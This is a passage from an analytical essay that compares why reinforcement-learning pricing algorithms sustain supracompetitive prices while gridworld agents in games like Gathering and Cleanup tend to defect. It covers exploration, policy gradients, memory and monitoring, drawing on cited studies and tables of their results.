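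Algorithms that update only the estimate for the price they charged get stuck through the lock-in that Chica and colleagues describe. If both firms charge 8, they earn 3 each, and if their estimates for every other price are below 3, neither will discover that charging 7.9 would win the whole market and earn 5.9. A firm that updates all its estimates would see the one for 7.9 rise towards 5.9 and would soon switch. Banchio and Mantegazza found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also disappears once learners update their estimates for both actions equally fast.

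Asker and colleagues then gave the firms a memory of the last round and a discount factor of 0.95. The median price was now 10, the monopoly price, for firms that learned only from the price they charged, and 6.25 for firms that learned from every price. Even 6.25 is well above the highest competitive price of 2.51, so learning from every price no longer restores competition. This is because a firm can calculate what a price cut would have earned this round, but not what would have followed. For that it relies on its estimate of the value of the state after the cut, which never occurs. If this untested estimate happens to be low, it deters the firm from cutting its price.

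Firms that remembered the last round but gave no weight to future profits charged a median of 8.75. Most of the gap between the competitive price and 10 therefore appeared even though the threat of later punishment couldn't influence their prices. This result comes from a market with all-or-nothing demand and starting estimates above any possible profit. It may not carry over to the logit market, where short-sighted firms earned little.

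Gridworld agents, like pricing algorithms, learn only from the actions they take. A player in Gathering that walks past its rival doesn't learn what reward firing would have brought. The closest thing to a difference is that gridworld agents use neural networks. Frick points out that changing one weight in a network changes the estimates for all states and actions, and therefore places actor-critic methods nearer to learners that update everything. This may keep the estimates for neglected actions from staying fixed, but the network extrapolates from similar cases, so the new estimates can easily be wrong.

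### Too little exploration

A firm that learns only from the prices it charges could make up for this by trying more prices. Asker and colleagues made their short-sighted firms experiment for 10,000 rounds and then stop. At the lowest rate of experimentation, the firms tried each price at least 14 times and the median final price was 8.03. At the highest rate, they tried each price at least 48 times and the median fell to 4.15, which is still about twice the competitive price. For the patient firms with a memory, experimenting lowered the median only from 10 to 9.58. Telling the algorithm that demand falls as the price rises lowered their median more, to 7.50.

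Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration and doesn't require especially sophisticated algorithms. In their simulations, a few independent learners ran batteries and saw only past market prices and their own payoffs. They quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Because the batteries store electricity, each decision to buy or sell affects what a learner can do later. The setting is therefore closer to a gridworld than the standard pricing game is, yet the learners did not end up competing hard.

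In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) examine how the amount and manner of exploration affect whether collusion is genuine or spurious. They report that learners sometimes reach high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible.

Results for simpler learners also suggest that the algorithm matters. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) studied bandit algorithms, which track how well each price has done without using the rival's last price. They prove that one large class of these algorithms, including Exp3, ends at or next to the competitive price. In their experiments, most other bandit algorithms did too. The main exception was UCB, which never chooses at random because it always picks the price with the highest optimistic estimate. Two identical copies of UCB kept prices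 high, but a UCB firm facing a different algorithm did not.

This fits what happened in the prisoner's dilemma, where learners with the same experience chose the same actions and never found out what exploiting the other would earn them. Random exploration makes the two learners sometimes choose different actions. According to Bichler and colleagues, Douglas and co-authors (2024) argue that deterministic bandits always learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and randomized ones never do. That is too strong as a general rule, since Banchio and Mantegazza's learners explored at random one time in ten and still cooperated most of the time.

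If pricing algorithms charge high prices because they explore too little, gridworld agents might defect simply because they explore enough. The early peace in Perolat and colleagues' orchard resembled high prices that come from too little exploration, because it lasted only until the players learned to use the beam. But this doesn't explain why the players didn't learn to keep the peace afterwards, as Q-learners in the pricing game do after their early price war.

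### Why plain policy gradients lead to defection

The clearest argument that the algorithm explains the difference comes from policy gradient methods in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster et al., 2017) introduced a method called LOLA and compared it with plain policy gradient learners. Each player remembers one round. Both get −1 a round if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. The plain learners ended in mutual defection, although tit-for-tat would have been an equilibrium that gave each player −1 a round.

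The reason is visible in the gradient. With the payoffs used so far (3, 4, 1 and 0), a player that cooperates with probability p, facing a rival that cooperates with probability y, earns on average

1 − p + 3y

Cooperating thus costs a player 1 and gives the rival 3. Suppose the rival cooperates with probability c after the player cooperated and with probability d after the player defected. Cooperating now costs 1 and raises the rival's cooperation next round by c − d. The slope of the player's discounted total with respect to p is therefore

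[3γ(c − d) − 1] / (1 − γ)

A policy gradient learner moves p in the direction that raises its discounted total reward, so it cooperates more when the slope of that total with respect to p is positive and defects more when the slope is negative.

A rival that has learned nothing yet cooperates half the time whatever the learner does, so c − d is 0. At γ = 0.95 the slope is then −20, and lowering p by 0.01 raises the discounted total by 0.2. Against tit-for-tat, c − d is 1 and the slope is +37, so the same learner would quickly learn to cooperate. The slope changes sign when c − d is about 0.35. Below that, the rival's reaction is too small to make up for what the learner loses by cooperating. With the payoffs in LOLA, c − d has to be more than 0.5 for the learner to gain by cooperating.

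Two plain learners could in principle develop such a gap on their own. Suppose each adjusts its own c and d directly, starting from one half, in very small steps. Both probabilities fall, each at a rate proportional to how often the learner meets the situation it applies to. As the players defect more, each sees its rival cooperate less often, so c falls more slowly than d and a gap opens. When d reaches zero, the gap is about 0.29, close to the 0.35 needed but still too small, and the pair ends in mutual defection.

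The slope treats the rival's policy as fixed, and this is the crucial omission. If a player punished defection more firmly, the rival's own slope would eventually turn positive and the rival would learn to cooperate. A plain learner gives itself no credit for this. LOLA does. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) sets it out, a plain learner improves its result against the rival's current policy θ₂, while a LOLA learner improves its result against the policy the rival will have after its next update:

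V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here V₁ and V₂ are the two players' discounted totals, θ₁ is the learner's own policy, η is the rival's learning rate, and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the rival's policy. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the learner can account for how its own behaviour affects what the rival learns. LOLA learners end up close to tit-for-tat with high probability. However, they are not independent learners, because they don't treat the rival as part of the environment.

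Starting plain learners near a strategy that reciprocates cooperation helps only partly. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) tried this in a version of the game where each player can see the other's policy. Plain learners ordinarily learned to defect, but those that started near such a strategy cooperated a lot at first. The gradient then pointed towards cooperating unconditionally, because defections are rare against a rival that nearly always reciprocates, and forgiving them barely lowers a player's payoff. The threat that supports cooperation therefore starts to weaken.

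*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) also found that pairs of plain gradient learners converged to mutual defection, even with a little noise in their updates. But when each learner played against a whole population with varied learning rates, the population settled near generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. A population with equal learning rates did the same if the updates were slightly noisy. The learners were still selfish and ignored one another's learning, so the gradient rule alone doesn't determine the outcome, even in this simple game.

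PPO also ended up defecting in all 25 runs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), after brief spells of cooperation while the policies were still nearly random. This is weak evidence, and the paper itself calls the test uninformative. The game was short and the players had no memory, so mutual defection was its equilibrium, and the methods that take the opponent's learning into account also ended up defecting in every run.

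Q-learners also ignore the rival's learning, so that alone can't explain why they do better. Unlike plain policy gradient learners, they keep old estimates. A plain policy gradient learner uses fresh experience to compare cooperation and defection against the rival's current behaviour, and at the start that comparison favours defection. A Q-learner escapes mutual defection partly because its estimate of the value of cooperating is out of date.

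### Gridworld agents that were Q-learners

If old estimates help Q-learners cooperate, Leibo and colleagues' deep Q-networks should have had some of the same advantage. Perolat and colleagues also used deep Q-networks. In both studies, the players learned to attack each other when apples were scarce. Policy gradients could explain why PPO failed in Harvest and A3C failed in Cleanup, but they can't explain these results from deep Q-networks.

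The learning algorithm matters, perhaps as much as anything else within pricing, but it doesn't account for the contrast between pricing games and gridworlds. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network instead of a table, and Deng and colleagues' DQNs did price competitively. But Banerjee's DQNs kept prices up, and Bertrand and colleagues got one to learn Pavlov in self-play, so DQNs can leave mutual defection when the game is small and the set-up is favourable. Leibo and colleagues also kept the algorithm fixed and changed only the game, and found that the same learner fired often or rarely depending on how fast apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed away.

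The most visible difference between the algorithms in the first two experiments is how long they keep exploring. In Calvano and colleagues' representative setting, the exploration rate ε fell below 0.1 after roughly 575,000 rounds and kept falling towards zero, while Leibo and colleagues stopped lowering it at 0.1. The pricing algorithms might have been able to settle into cooperation because they eventually stopped making random moves, while the gridworld agents never did.

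But the two numbers measure different things. In the pricing game, a single random action can undercut the other firm. Nine of the 15 allowed prices lie below 1.78, so a firm that normally charges 1.78 and explores with ε = 0.1 would cut its price by accident in 6 percent of rounds. Two such firms would produce an accidental cut about every 8 rounds. Since prices took 5 to 7 rounds to recover from a cut, the firms would spend most of their time in price wars or recovering from them.

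In Gathering, one random action is a move, a turn or a single shot. At ε = 0.1 with eight actions, a player fires at random in 1.25 percent of steps, or about 12 times in an episode of 1,000 steps. Most of these shots hit nothing, and it takes two hits to remove the rival, so accidental attacks should rarely do real harm. By this measure, an exploration rate of 0.1 would disturb cooperation far more in the pricing game than in Gathering.

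The same arithmetic makes it harder for a Gathering player to discover a good attack by accident, since it would have to turn, aim and fire twice in the right order. With constant exploration, the player never stops looking for one, but experiments in smaller games indicate that an exploration rate of 0.1 doesn't rule out cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza's learners cooperated most of the time at that rate, and in den Boer and colleagues' two-price market the same rate reduced the number of colluding pairs without eliminating them. A cleaner test would let ε fade to zero in Gathering to see whether the players fire less, and hold it at 0.1 in the logit market to see how far prices fall.

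## Do small state and action spaces and long training explain it?

In the standard pricing game, a learner has time to try every price in every situation many times. No gridworld learner can try every action that thoroughly, so gridworld agents might defect because they never get enough practice at anything better. Game size and training length belong together in this argument because both affect how often a learner meets each situation.

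On paper, the pricing games are far smaller than the gridworlds and get far more training for their size. The pricing table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 cells, and training took about 850,000 rounds at Calvano and colleagues' mid-range settings, or roughly 250 per cell.

In Gathering, each learner's image consists of 1,008 numbers (three colour values for each of 16 × 21 squares). To estimate roughly how many situations can arise, suppose a small map has 200 open squares and ten apple sites. Each of the two players can be on any square, facing any of four directions, and each apple is either there or eaten. That gives about 655 million situations, or 5.2 billion cells in a table with one cell for each situation and each of eight actions. Leibo and colleagues trained for 40 million steps, which would leave at least 99% of those cells unvisited.

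This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because a neural network doesn't learn each image separately. Learning to walk to an apple from one square helps it do the same from many other squares. If the network that Leibo and colleagues used is fully connected, it has about 33,600 adjustable weights, only ten times the number of cells in the pricing table. Counting how often the learners faced the dilemma is therefore more useful than counting how often they saw each image.

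### How often did they play the dilemma?

A pricing round is one complete play of the dilemma, but Gathering has no natural equivalent. Its learners trained for 40 million steps, split into 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Each episode could be counted as one play, because cooperation depends on behaviour over the whole episode. On that count, the gridworld learners had about a twentieth as much practice as the pricing algorithms. Counting every step as a play instead gives them 47 times as much.

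The closest match to a price cut is probably one encounter, in which a player finds its rival, aims, fires twice and then has the apples to itself. If that takes about 50 steps, the players had time for 800,000 encounters, almost the same as the number of pricing rounds. The claim that pricing algorithms get more practice depends mostly on the unit used to count practice.

In Gathering, when the players' rate of firing changed late in training, it almost always rose. If they defected because training stopped too early, they should have become more peaceful as training went on. Prices in the standard market, by contrast, fall early on and rise later.

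### Larger pricing games

Calvano and colleagues tested size directly by adding firms, prices or memory to their market without changing the rate at which exploration fades. The table below combines their results with the number of times random exploration alone would bring a firm to each cell, calculated from their formula. The forced cut is the price cut that earns the most in the round when it happens.

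| Market | Cells per firm | Random visits per cell | Profit gain Δ | Forced cut did not pay | Rounds until prices recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 firms, 15 prices (standard) | 3,375 | about 20 | 85% | 94% | 6 |
| 2 firms, 50 prices | 125,000 | 0.6 | 71% | 93% | 13 |
| 2 firms, 100 prices | 1,000,000 | under 0.1 | 70% | 99% | 23 |
| 2 firms, memory of two rounds | 759,375 | under 0.1 | 57% | 44% | 24 |
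| 3 firms | 50,625 | 1 | 64% | 88% | 12 |
| 3 firms, more exploration | 50,625 | 17 | 75% | 91% | 8 |
| 4 firms | 759,375 | under 0.1 | 56% | 90% | 18 |

Profits fall as the table grows, but they stay far above the competitive level even when the table has 300 times as many cells. Too little training accounts for part of the fall. Adding a third firm reduced the profit gain from 85 to 64 percent, but it recovered to 75 percent when exploration faded more slowly and the firms used a lower learning rate. Some of the remaining gap may be unrelated to learning, since theory predicts that collusion is harder with more firms.

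The test with a longer memory better isolates the effect of state-space size, because the market stays the same. Firms that remember two rounds can still use any strategy that needs only one, so perfect learners would lose nothing. But the profit gain fell to 57 percent, and a forced price cut was profitable in more than half of the sessions. A larger state space can therefore weaken collusion even when it gives the firms more information.

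A small state space doesn't produce collusion. Firms with no memory have only 15 Q-table cells each, and Calvano and colleagues found that they settled in about 5,000 rounds. Their profit gain was 19 percent, and the spacing of the allowed prices can explain 12 percentage points of that. The smallest game had the lowest profits because firms without memory can't respond to a price cut.

### What happens when training stops too soon

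The 100-price market gives a very different result when the training budget is fixed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the standard market and trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for 2 million rounds at each of several grid sizes. They scored the average price on a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price). The score was 0.64 with 15 prices, 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200.

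These figures measure prices, not profit gains. Profit rises faster than price at first, so if both firms charge the same price, an index of 0.64 corresponds to a profit gain (Δ) of about 84 percent and an index of 0.24 to about 37 percent. The 37 percent gain is still only around half of what Calvano and colleagues found with 100 prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the decline to what they call a visitation funnel. As exploration fades, the firms visit only a narrow range of states around their usual prices, and the rest of the table keeps its starting values or reflects a few early visits. A finer grid spreads the same exploration over more cells.

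The starting values may explain the result more precisely. In the original experiment, they were set as if the rival priced at random, and the best price against that rival is about 1.58, or 0.24 on the index. With 100 or 200 prices, nearly every pair ended up almost exactly there. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used the same starting values, their firms were still charging roughly what they would have charged before learning anything.

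Those firms would probably have raised their prices with more time. Two firms that both charge 1.58 earn 0.27 each per round, but their starting values are based on earning 0.31. Each firm would gradually lower its estimate for 1.58, try another price, and keep searching until it found one that earned more than it expected from the untried prices. Calvano and colleagues ended a session only after strategies had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, which allows time for such a search. Some of the 70 percent profit gain with 100 prices may therefore come from optimistic starting values rather than punishment, even though forced cuts were almost never profitable. Prices took 23 rounds to recover from a cut, but the same delay could occur if firms were passing through states they had rarely visited.

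Undertrained pricing algorithms may therefore keep charging whatever price their starting values favour, which is moderately high in this market, instead of competing. Long training also doesn't keep raising prices in the 15-price market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran one pair for 10 million rounds, and its index was 0.64, slightly below the 0.67 average in their main runs of 2 million.

### Practice against a rival that doesn't respond

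Visit counts also leave out how the rival was pricing during those visits. Frick points out that firms pricing at random would need only 3,375 × 20 = 67,500 rounds to visit each cell 20 times on average. The Q-learners in the standard market needed about a million. In Frick's explanation, firms can't learn to collude while they explore, because a rival that prices at random never punishes a price cut. The best reply to such a rival is the price that earns the most in the current round, and more visits to each cell would not change that.

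The timing of exploration makes this problem severe. In the two-price market that den Boer and colleagues analysed, the Pavlov strategy became an equilibrium only after the exploration rate fell below 0.29. In the representative setting of Calvano and colleagues, the rate reaches that level after about 310,000 rounds. A random visit to a given cell usually requires three random choices, both firms' last prices and the firm's own new one, so such visits become rare much faster than the exploration rate falls. By round 310,000, about 98 percent of them have already happened. Each cell can then expect only half a random visit in the whole period when the rival's responses are reasonably predictable. (The threshold comes from a smaller market, so the exact share would differ.)

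More random exploration could therefore prevent collusion. Bichler and colleagues' survey of algorithmic pricing includes a result in which Q-learners with a high enough exploration rate did not collude at all. The recovery with three firms is consistent with this, because exploration there still faded to zero and the firms had time to adapt to each other afterwards.

Whether punishments work also depends on the cells that firms rarely visit late in training. In the 1,024 pairs of firms that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied, a forced price cut lasting one round was unprofitable 92 percent of the time. But a firm that planned several rounds ahead could usually exploit its rival's responses. The researchers froze one firm's strategy and computed the most profitable reply to it, allowing any sequence of prices. In all but one pair, at least one firm could have earned more, and the average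 gain was 17.5 percent of discounted profit.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their strategies stopped changing, the average gain fell to 10.4 percent. So longer training seems to remove some of the weaknesses, though five pairs is a small sample.

Even 10.4 percent is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding that firms lost only 0.2 percent on average by not playing their best reply. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier calculation considered only one-round departures, but Calvano and colleagues describe their loss as the gap to a full best reply, so this may not explain the difference. Until someone runs both calculations on the same strategies, the share of sessions that ended in equilibrium is weaker evidence of real punishment than it first appeared. Deng and colleagues' deep Q-network gives another reason to doubt the punishment,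 because it found a profitable way to undercut a frozen Q-learner.

### Faster routes to high prices

Learning to punish price cuts doesn't always take hundreds of thousands of rounds. Frick's learners, which use neural networks to generalise from each price to nearby ones, learned to do it within 50,000 rounds in some runs. If a round lasts an hour, that is about six years, compared with 97 years for 850,000 rounds. The faster learners were less successful, with an average profit gain of about 30 percent. With three firms, the gain was about 25 percent and learning took a similar time. With four, it took about 100,000 rounds before punishments made a sizable share of price cuts unprofitable.

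Better-directed exploration also shortens training for a tabular Q-learner. In one variation, Calvano and colleagues used Boltzmann exploration, in which a firm experiments more often with prices that it already rates highly. Sessions settled in under 400,000 rounds on average, compared with more than 1.5 million in the representative setting, and the profit gain was similar, at 86 percent against 85. But only 9 percent of sessions ended in equilibrium, down from about half, and price cuts were profitable in about 16 percent. Short training may therefore be enough to produce high prices but not reliable punishment.

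### When defecting is a skill

The pricing game has more actions than Gathering, 15 against eight, but its action space is simpler because each price is a complete move. A firm can undercut its rival, punish a price cut or return to the old price with a single choice, and it only has to learn when to do each.

No single action in Gathering amounts to defecting, because removing a rival takes two hits. Even if the rival stood still and the player needed only one turn to aim at it, random play would produce "turn, fire, fire" only once in 512 attempts on average. The attack then brings no reward until the player collects apples that the rival would have taken. A learner therefore has to learn how to defect while also learning whether defecting increases its reward.

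In Gathering, a player must learn to aim before it can retaliate, just as it must before it can attack. A pricing algorithm can, in principle, punish a price cut from its first round. Fear of retaliation can keep two Gathering players from attacking each other only after both have learned to shoot, which they learn mainly by shooting. This could make peace based on retaliation harder to reach, but the need to learn to aim also delays the fighting that would make retaliation necessary.

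Leibo and colleagues varied three properties of the learners in both Gathering and Wolfpack, where defecting means hunting alone.

| Change to the learner | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | More defection | Less defection |
| Larger store of past experience | Less defection | Less defection |
| Higher discount factor γ | More defection | More defection |

The effect of network size is the most informative. Leibo and colleagues argue that a larger network helps an agent learn whichever behaviour is harder, which is attacking in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. This explanation fits the results in both games, but they proposed it after the experiment. The experiment compared only two network sizes and did not measure aiming or coordination separately.

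In Gathering, weaker learners defect less, the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty in learning made gridworld agents defect. In a complex enough game, agents can stay peaceful because they are bad at fighting, much as pricing algorithms can keep prices high because they have failed to discover a profitable price cut.

The store of experience held either the last 100,000 steps (100 episodes) or the last million (1,000 episodes). Leibo and colleagues suggest that a larger store shows a learner more of how the other player behaves, which helps it dodge the beam more than aim it in Gathering, and helps the wolves coordinate in Wolfpack. A larger store also contains more outdated behaviour, which may be another reason, because outdated estimates helped Q-learners leave mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

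Pricing algorithms earned more when they gave more weight to the future, but players in Gathering attacked more when they did so. Undercutting a rival raises a firm's profit at once but lowers it later, so a patient firm has more reason not to do it. Attacking a rival in Gathering takes time now but brings extra apples later, so a patient player has more reason to attack.

### Can complexity predict defection?

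The other gridworlds differ from Gathering in whether cooperating or defecting is harder to learn. In Cleanup, eating apples is easier to learn than cleaning the river, so complexity probably makes cooperation harder there. In Perolat and colleagues' orchard game, players learned to strip the map of apples long before they learned to defend it.

Learners often end up defecting in all these games when resources are scarce, whether cooperation or defection is harder to learn, so complexity alone can't explain the pattern. Shrinking the world doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) found that learners on a fully visible grid of 25 squares still settled on the worse of two equilibria in some versions of a hunting game.

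The size of the state and action spaces and the length of training explain part of the variation within pricing games, where larger tables with the same exploration led to lower profits. They might also explain why gridworld agents rarely develop the careful responses that a punishment strategy needs. But an agent that fails to learn such responses won't necessarily attack its rival. Predicting whether it will requires knowing how hard attacking is to learn and how soon it brings reward, and the number of states doesn't determine either.

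## Do seeing the rival's price and knowing who caused a loss explain it?

A player can punish a defector only if it can tell that somebody defected. An independent learner can do this only if some trace of the defection reaches it (sight), the trace lasts until the learner can respond (memory), and the learner connects the defection with its own loss (attribution). The standard pricing game provides all three, while Cleanup, the gridworld with the polluted river, provides very little of any of them.

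Information alone doesn't seem to explain the different results. When experimenters took information away from pricing algorithms, profits often stayed high, and independent learners still failed to cooperate in a small gridworld where nothing was hidden.

### What a learner can know in each game

In the standard pricing game, each firm's state includes the exact price its rival just charged. Calvano and colleagues consider this perfect monitoring reasonable for many online marketplaces, since Amazon lets sellers look up the current and past prices of any product.

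The cause of a loss is just as easy to identify. Demand is fixed, so a firm's profit depends only on the two prices. A firm that charges 1.78 earns about 0.32 if its rival does the same and about 0.18 if the rival cuts to 1.51. Only the rival's cut could have caused that loss, and the next state includes the rival's price.

A Q-learner learns which price is most profitable after each pair of prices, so it can punish a price cut without assigning blame. The punishment is a low price that is most profitable after a cut. The firm that made the cut is deterred only if it learns that the cut led to lower profits later. In the pricing game, the price war starts one round after the cut, in a state that records the cut.

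In Cleanup, suppose two of the five players have been cleaning the river and one leaves to eat apples. The players in the field may not see the river. Waste builds up gradually, so apple growth slows only some time later, and all five players share the loss. By then, a player sees only that apples are scarce and can't tell which of the five, itself included, is responsible.

Even if a player worked out who had left and fined the deserter with the beam, the fine would come long after the desertion. By then the deserter would be doing something else, probably eating, and might learn that eating near that player is dangerous. Hughes and colleagues' penalties for unequal earnings stopped helping when they arrived late, which suggests that such delays matter.

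### Do gridworld agents remember anything?

Leibo and colleagues' agents appear to have acted on the current image alone. Gathering has only one other player, so it is obvious who fired. But a player that returns after a removal sees some apples and perhaps its rival, and nothing in the image shows that the rival shot it. The player can react to an attack in progress but can't treat a rival that attacked 50 steps ago differently from one that has never attacked. In this respect it resembles a pricing algorithm without memory.

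Researchers often give later agents, trained with A3C or PPO, a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier images from one step to the next. An agent with such a network could remember who fired or who stopped cleaning. But it still has to learn that these events are worth remembering from the same delayed rewards that make it hard to tell who caused a loss.

The players' lack of memory could explain why peace in Gathering doesn't depend on retaliation. But it can't explain why fighting varies with the supply of apples, because the players had the same view and memory whether apples were scarce or plentiful.

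### Pricing without memory

The simplest way to prevent punishment in a pricing game is to remove the firms' memory. In Calvano and colleagues' market, this removed most of the extra profit, so memory looks essential there.

In other markets, though, learners with no memory did better than they would have under competition. Waltman and Kaymak (2008), whose work Calvano and colleagues discuss, had Q-learners choose how much to produce. The learners held back output, which raises the price, and they held back even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to the future. Two other examples are Asker and colleagues' short-sighted firms and Banchio and Mantegazza's learners with two estimates each.

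These results seem to depend on the firms acting at the same time. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let two Q-learners in the logit market change their prices at random moments. Whenever one firm changed its price, the other changed its own at the same moment with probability q. At q = 1 the firms always moved together, and at q = 0 they moved independently. Firms without memory earned profits well above the competitive level when q was high and exploration was low, but close to it when q = 0.

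The cycle Banchio and Mantegazza describe requires both firms to return to high prices together. If only one firm can change its price, it raises it alone, loses its customers to the rival and learns that high prices earn less. To show this, Conjeaud and colleagues trained two firms, each choosing between two prices, for 100,000 simultaneous updates and then switched to independently timed updates. The firms' estimates then fell steadily, and they ended up charging the low price most of the time.

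Memory can also be unequal. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, used Klein's game, where two firms take turns and the monopoly price is 1/2. One firm always remembered its rival's last price. The other remembered the same thing, nothing at all, or its own last price as well. The table shows where 1,000 runs of each version ended, with average profits calculated from Siegieda's groups of runs. (One printed profit, 0.007 for firms charging about 2/3, must be a misprint for roughly 0.11.)

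| Final outcome | Equal memory | One firm without memory | One firm with longer memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1/6 | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| Both charge 1/3 | 42% | 16% | 41% |
| Both charge 1/2 (monopoly) | 25% | 8% | 51% |
| Both charge 2/3 | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Price cycles | 30% | 0% | 5% |
| Average profit per firm | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.117 |

Removing one firm's memory was enough to bring most runs down to a price of 1/6. This is effectively a competitive price, because the only lower price on the grid is zero and neither firm could gain by undercutting. Siegieda instead calls it minimally supracompetitive and concludes that unequal memory stabilizes collusion. Siegieda also writes that prices were higher with unequal memory than with equal memory, but the average in the paper's tables is about 0.23 with unequal memory and 0.42 with equal memory.

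The result makes sense if punishment matters. A firm with memory can respond to price cuts by a firm without it, but nothing deters the firm with memory from undercutting. In the 26 percent of runs that stayed above 1/6, the firm with memory missed a chance to earn more by undercutting. At the monopoly price each firm earns 0.125, but the firm with memory could have earned 0.222 by charging 1/3, at least until its rival learned to charge a different price.

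### Seeing only the market price

A firm can remember the last round and still not know what its rival did. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) studied this case with two Q-learners that choose quantities. The market price is a demand level, either 290 or 310 with equal probability, minus the firms' total output. Each firm produces 100 under competition and 75 under joint monopoly. The state consists only of last round's market price.

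Suppose a firm produces 75 and the price is 140. Demand may have been low while the rival also produced 75, or demand may have been high while the rival cheated by producing 95. Roughly a third of the possible prices are ambiguous like this, even to a firm that knows its own output.

Calzolari and colleagues compared the profit gains with those of firms that saw both outputs. They also ran a version with much larger shocks, where demand took one of five levels from 250 to 350 and firms could choose from more outputs.

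| What the firms see | Steady demand | Small shocks | Large shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outputs | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Only the market price | 90% | 76% | 72% |

With steady demand, firms that saw only the price earned more than firms that saw both outputs. The price then reveals total output exactly, and there are far fewer states to learn. Small shocks reduced the profit gain by 13 points for firms that saw only the price and by 4 points for firms that saw both outputs, so imperfect monitoring itself accounts for about 9 points. For the large shocks, the same calculation gives about 18 points (the paper says 17). That loss is real, but most of the profit gain remains.

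The firms coped by punishing low prices whatever had caused them. With such a short memory, a price war might never end, because a firm that produces more whenever the last price was low will keep the price low. On average, the learned strategies avoid this by responding only partially to a low price.

A made-up rule shows how that works. Suppose two firms sell at a price equal to demand minus their total output. Demand is steady at 300 and each firm normally produces 80, so the price is 140. For every 5 points the price is below 140, each firm adds 2 units of output in the next round. One firm cheats by producing 100, which lowers the price to 120. Both firms then produce 88, and the price rises to 124. In the next round they produce 86.4, and it rises to 127.2. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the firms can tell from the price alone how much punishment is left. A bad demand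 shock would start the same price war even if neither firm had cheated.

Calzolari and colleagues also forced one firm to overproduce, and on average its rival responded by producing more before both returned to normal. Individual strategies varied a great deal, so Den Boer and colleagues' warning about averages applies here too. Longer memory didn't help. The profit gain was 76 percent when the algorithms remembered two rounds of prices and 65 percent when they remembered three, presumably because the larger tables were harder to learn.

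The runs with more than two firms are the most direct evidence on whether firms need to know who caused a loss. With three firms, a firm can't tell from a low price which of the other two overproduced, yet the profit gain was still 73 percent. With four firms, it was 67 percent. Firms don't have to identify the cheater if each one punishes all the others when the price falls.

Players in Cleanup could in principle do the same by neglecting the river for a while whenever apples run short, and they would only need to see the apples to do it. But this punishment looks exactly like the selfish neglect it is supposed to deter, so a player would have trouble learning that cleaning more now will bring the others back to the river later.

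Cooperation can still break down when a learner mistakes the cause of a loss. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), when both Q-learners observed demand, they lowered their prices in booms, when undercutting would gain the most, and kept them relatively high in slumps. When only one firm observed demand, the other treated its low boom prices as defection. This led to price wars and low prices in both booms and slumps. The false alarms were probably more damaging here because they came from the rival's regular pricing rather than from bad luck that affected both firms.

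### Which information favours collusion?

Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, analyses the same problem mathematically for actor-critic algorithms that choose quantities and observe a common state. Possnig shows that their long-run behaviour follows a differential equation, so they can settle on an equilibrium only if it is stable, meaning that learning leads back to it after a small disturbance. Whether competing in every round is stable depends on what the state records.

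If the state is only last round's price, the chance of each price depends on what the firms just produced, not on the previous state. Stability then depends only on how strongly a firm's best output responds to its rival's output in a single round. In common textbook markets, this response is weak enough for the algorithms to learn the competitive outcome.

Possnig then constructs a richer state with two values, where the effect of a change in output on the next state depends on the current state. The firms can produce little in one state and punish with high output in the other. Under certain conditions on profits, the algorithms never learn the competitive equilibrium and have a positive chance of learning the collusive one. In a simulation, learners that started close to the competitive equilibrium moved towards collusion.

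Possnig proves that firms that see only the last price can learn to compete, but not that they always will. The result therefore doesn't contradict Calzolari and colleagues, whose firms saw only the last price and still earned high profits. The theory adds that the kind of information in the state matters as well as the amount. A state that separates normal times from punishment can make competition unstable, but one that doesn't may leave competition stable, even if it describes the market in detail.

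### Information that comes late or at odd times

Conjeaud and colleagues also tested firms with memory, and the kind of information these firms had made a large difference. Some saw the rival's current price when they chose their own. Others saw the average price the rival had charged since their own last change. With simultaneous moves, the two prices are the same, and both kinds of firm colluded.

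When the firms moved independently, those that saw the current price still earned high profits. To check for punishment, Conjeaud and colleagues forced price cuts and found that a clustering program could distinguish the trained firms' reactions from those of untrained firms. The firms that saw only an average showed hardly any recognizable punishment, and their profits were barely higher than those from random pricing.

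These firms lost the ability to punish, but their prices still weren't competitive. Random pricing alone gives a profit gain of roughly 40 percent in this market.

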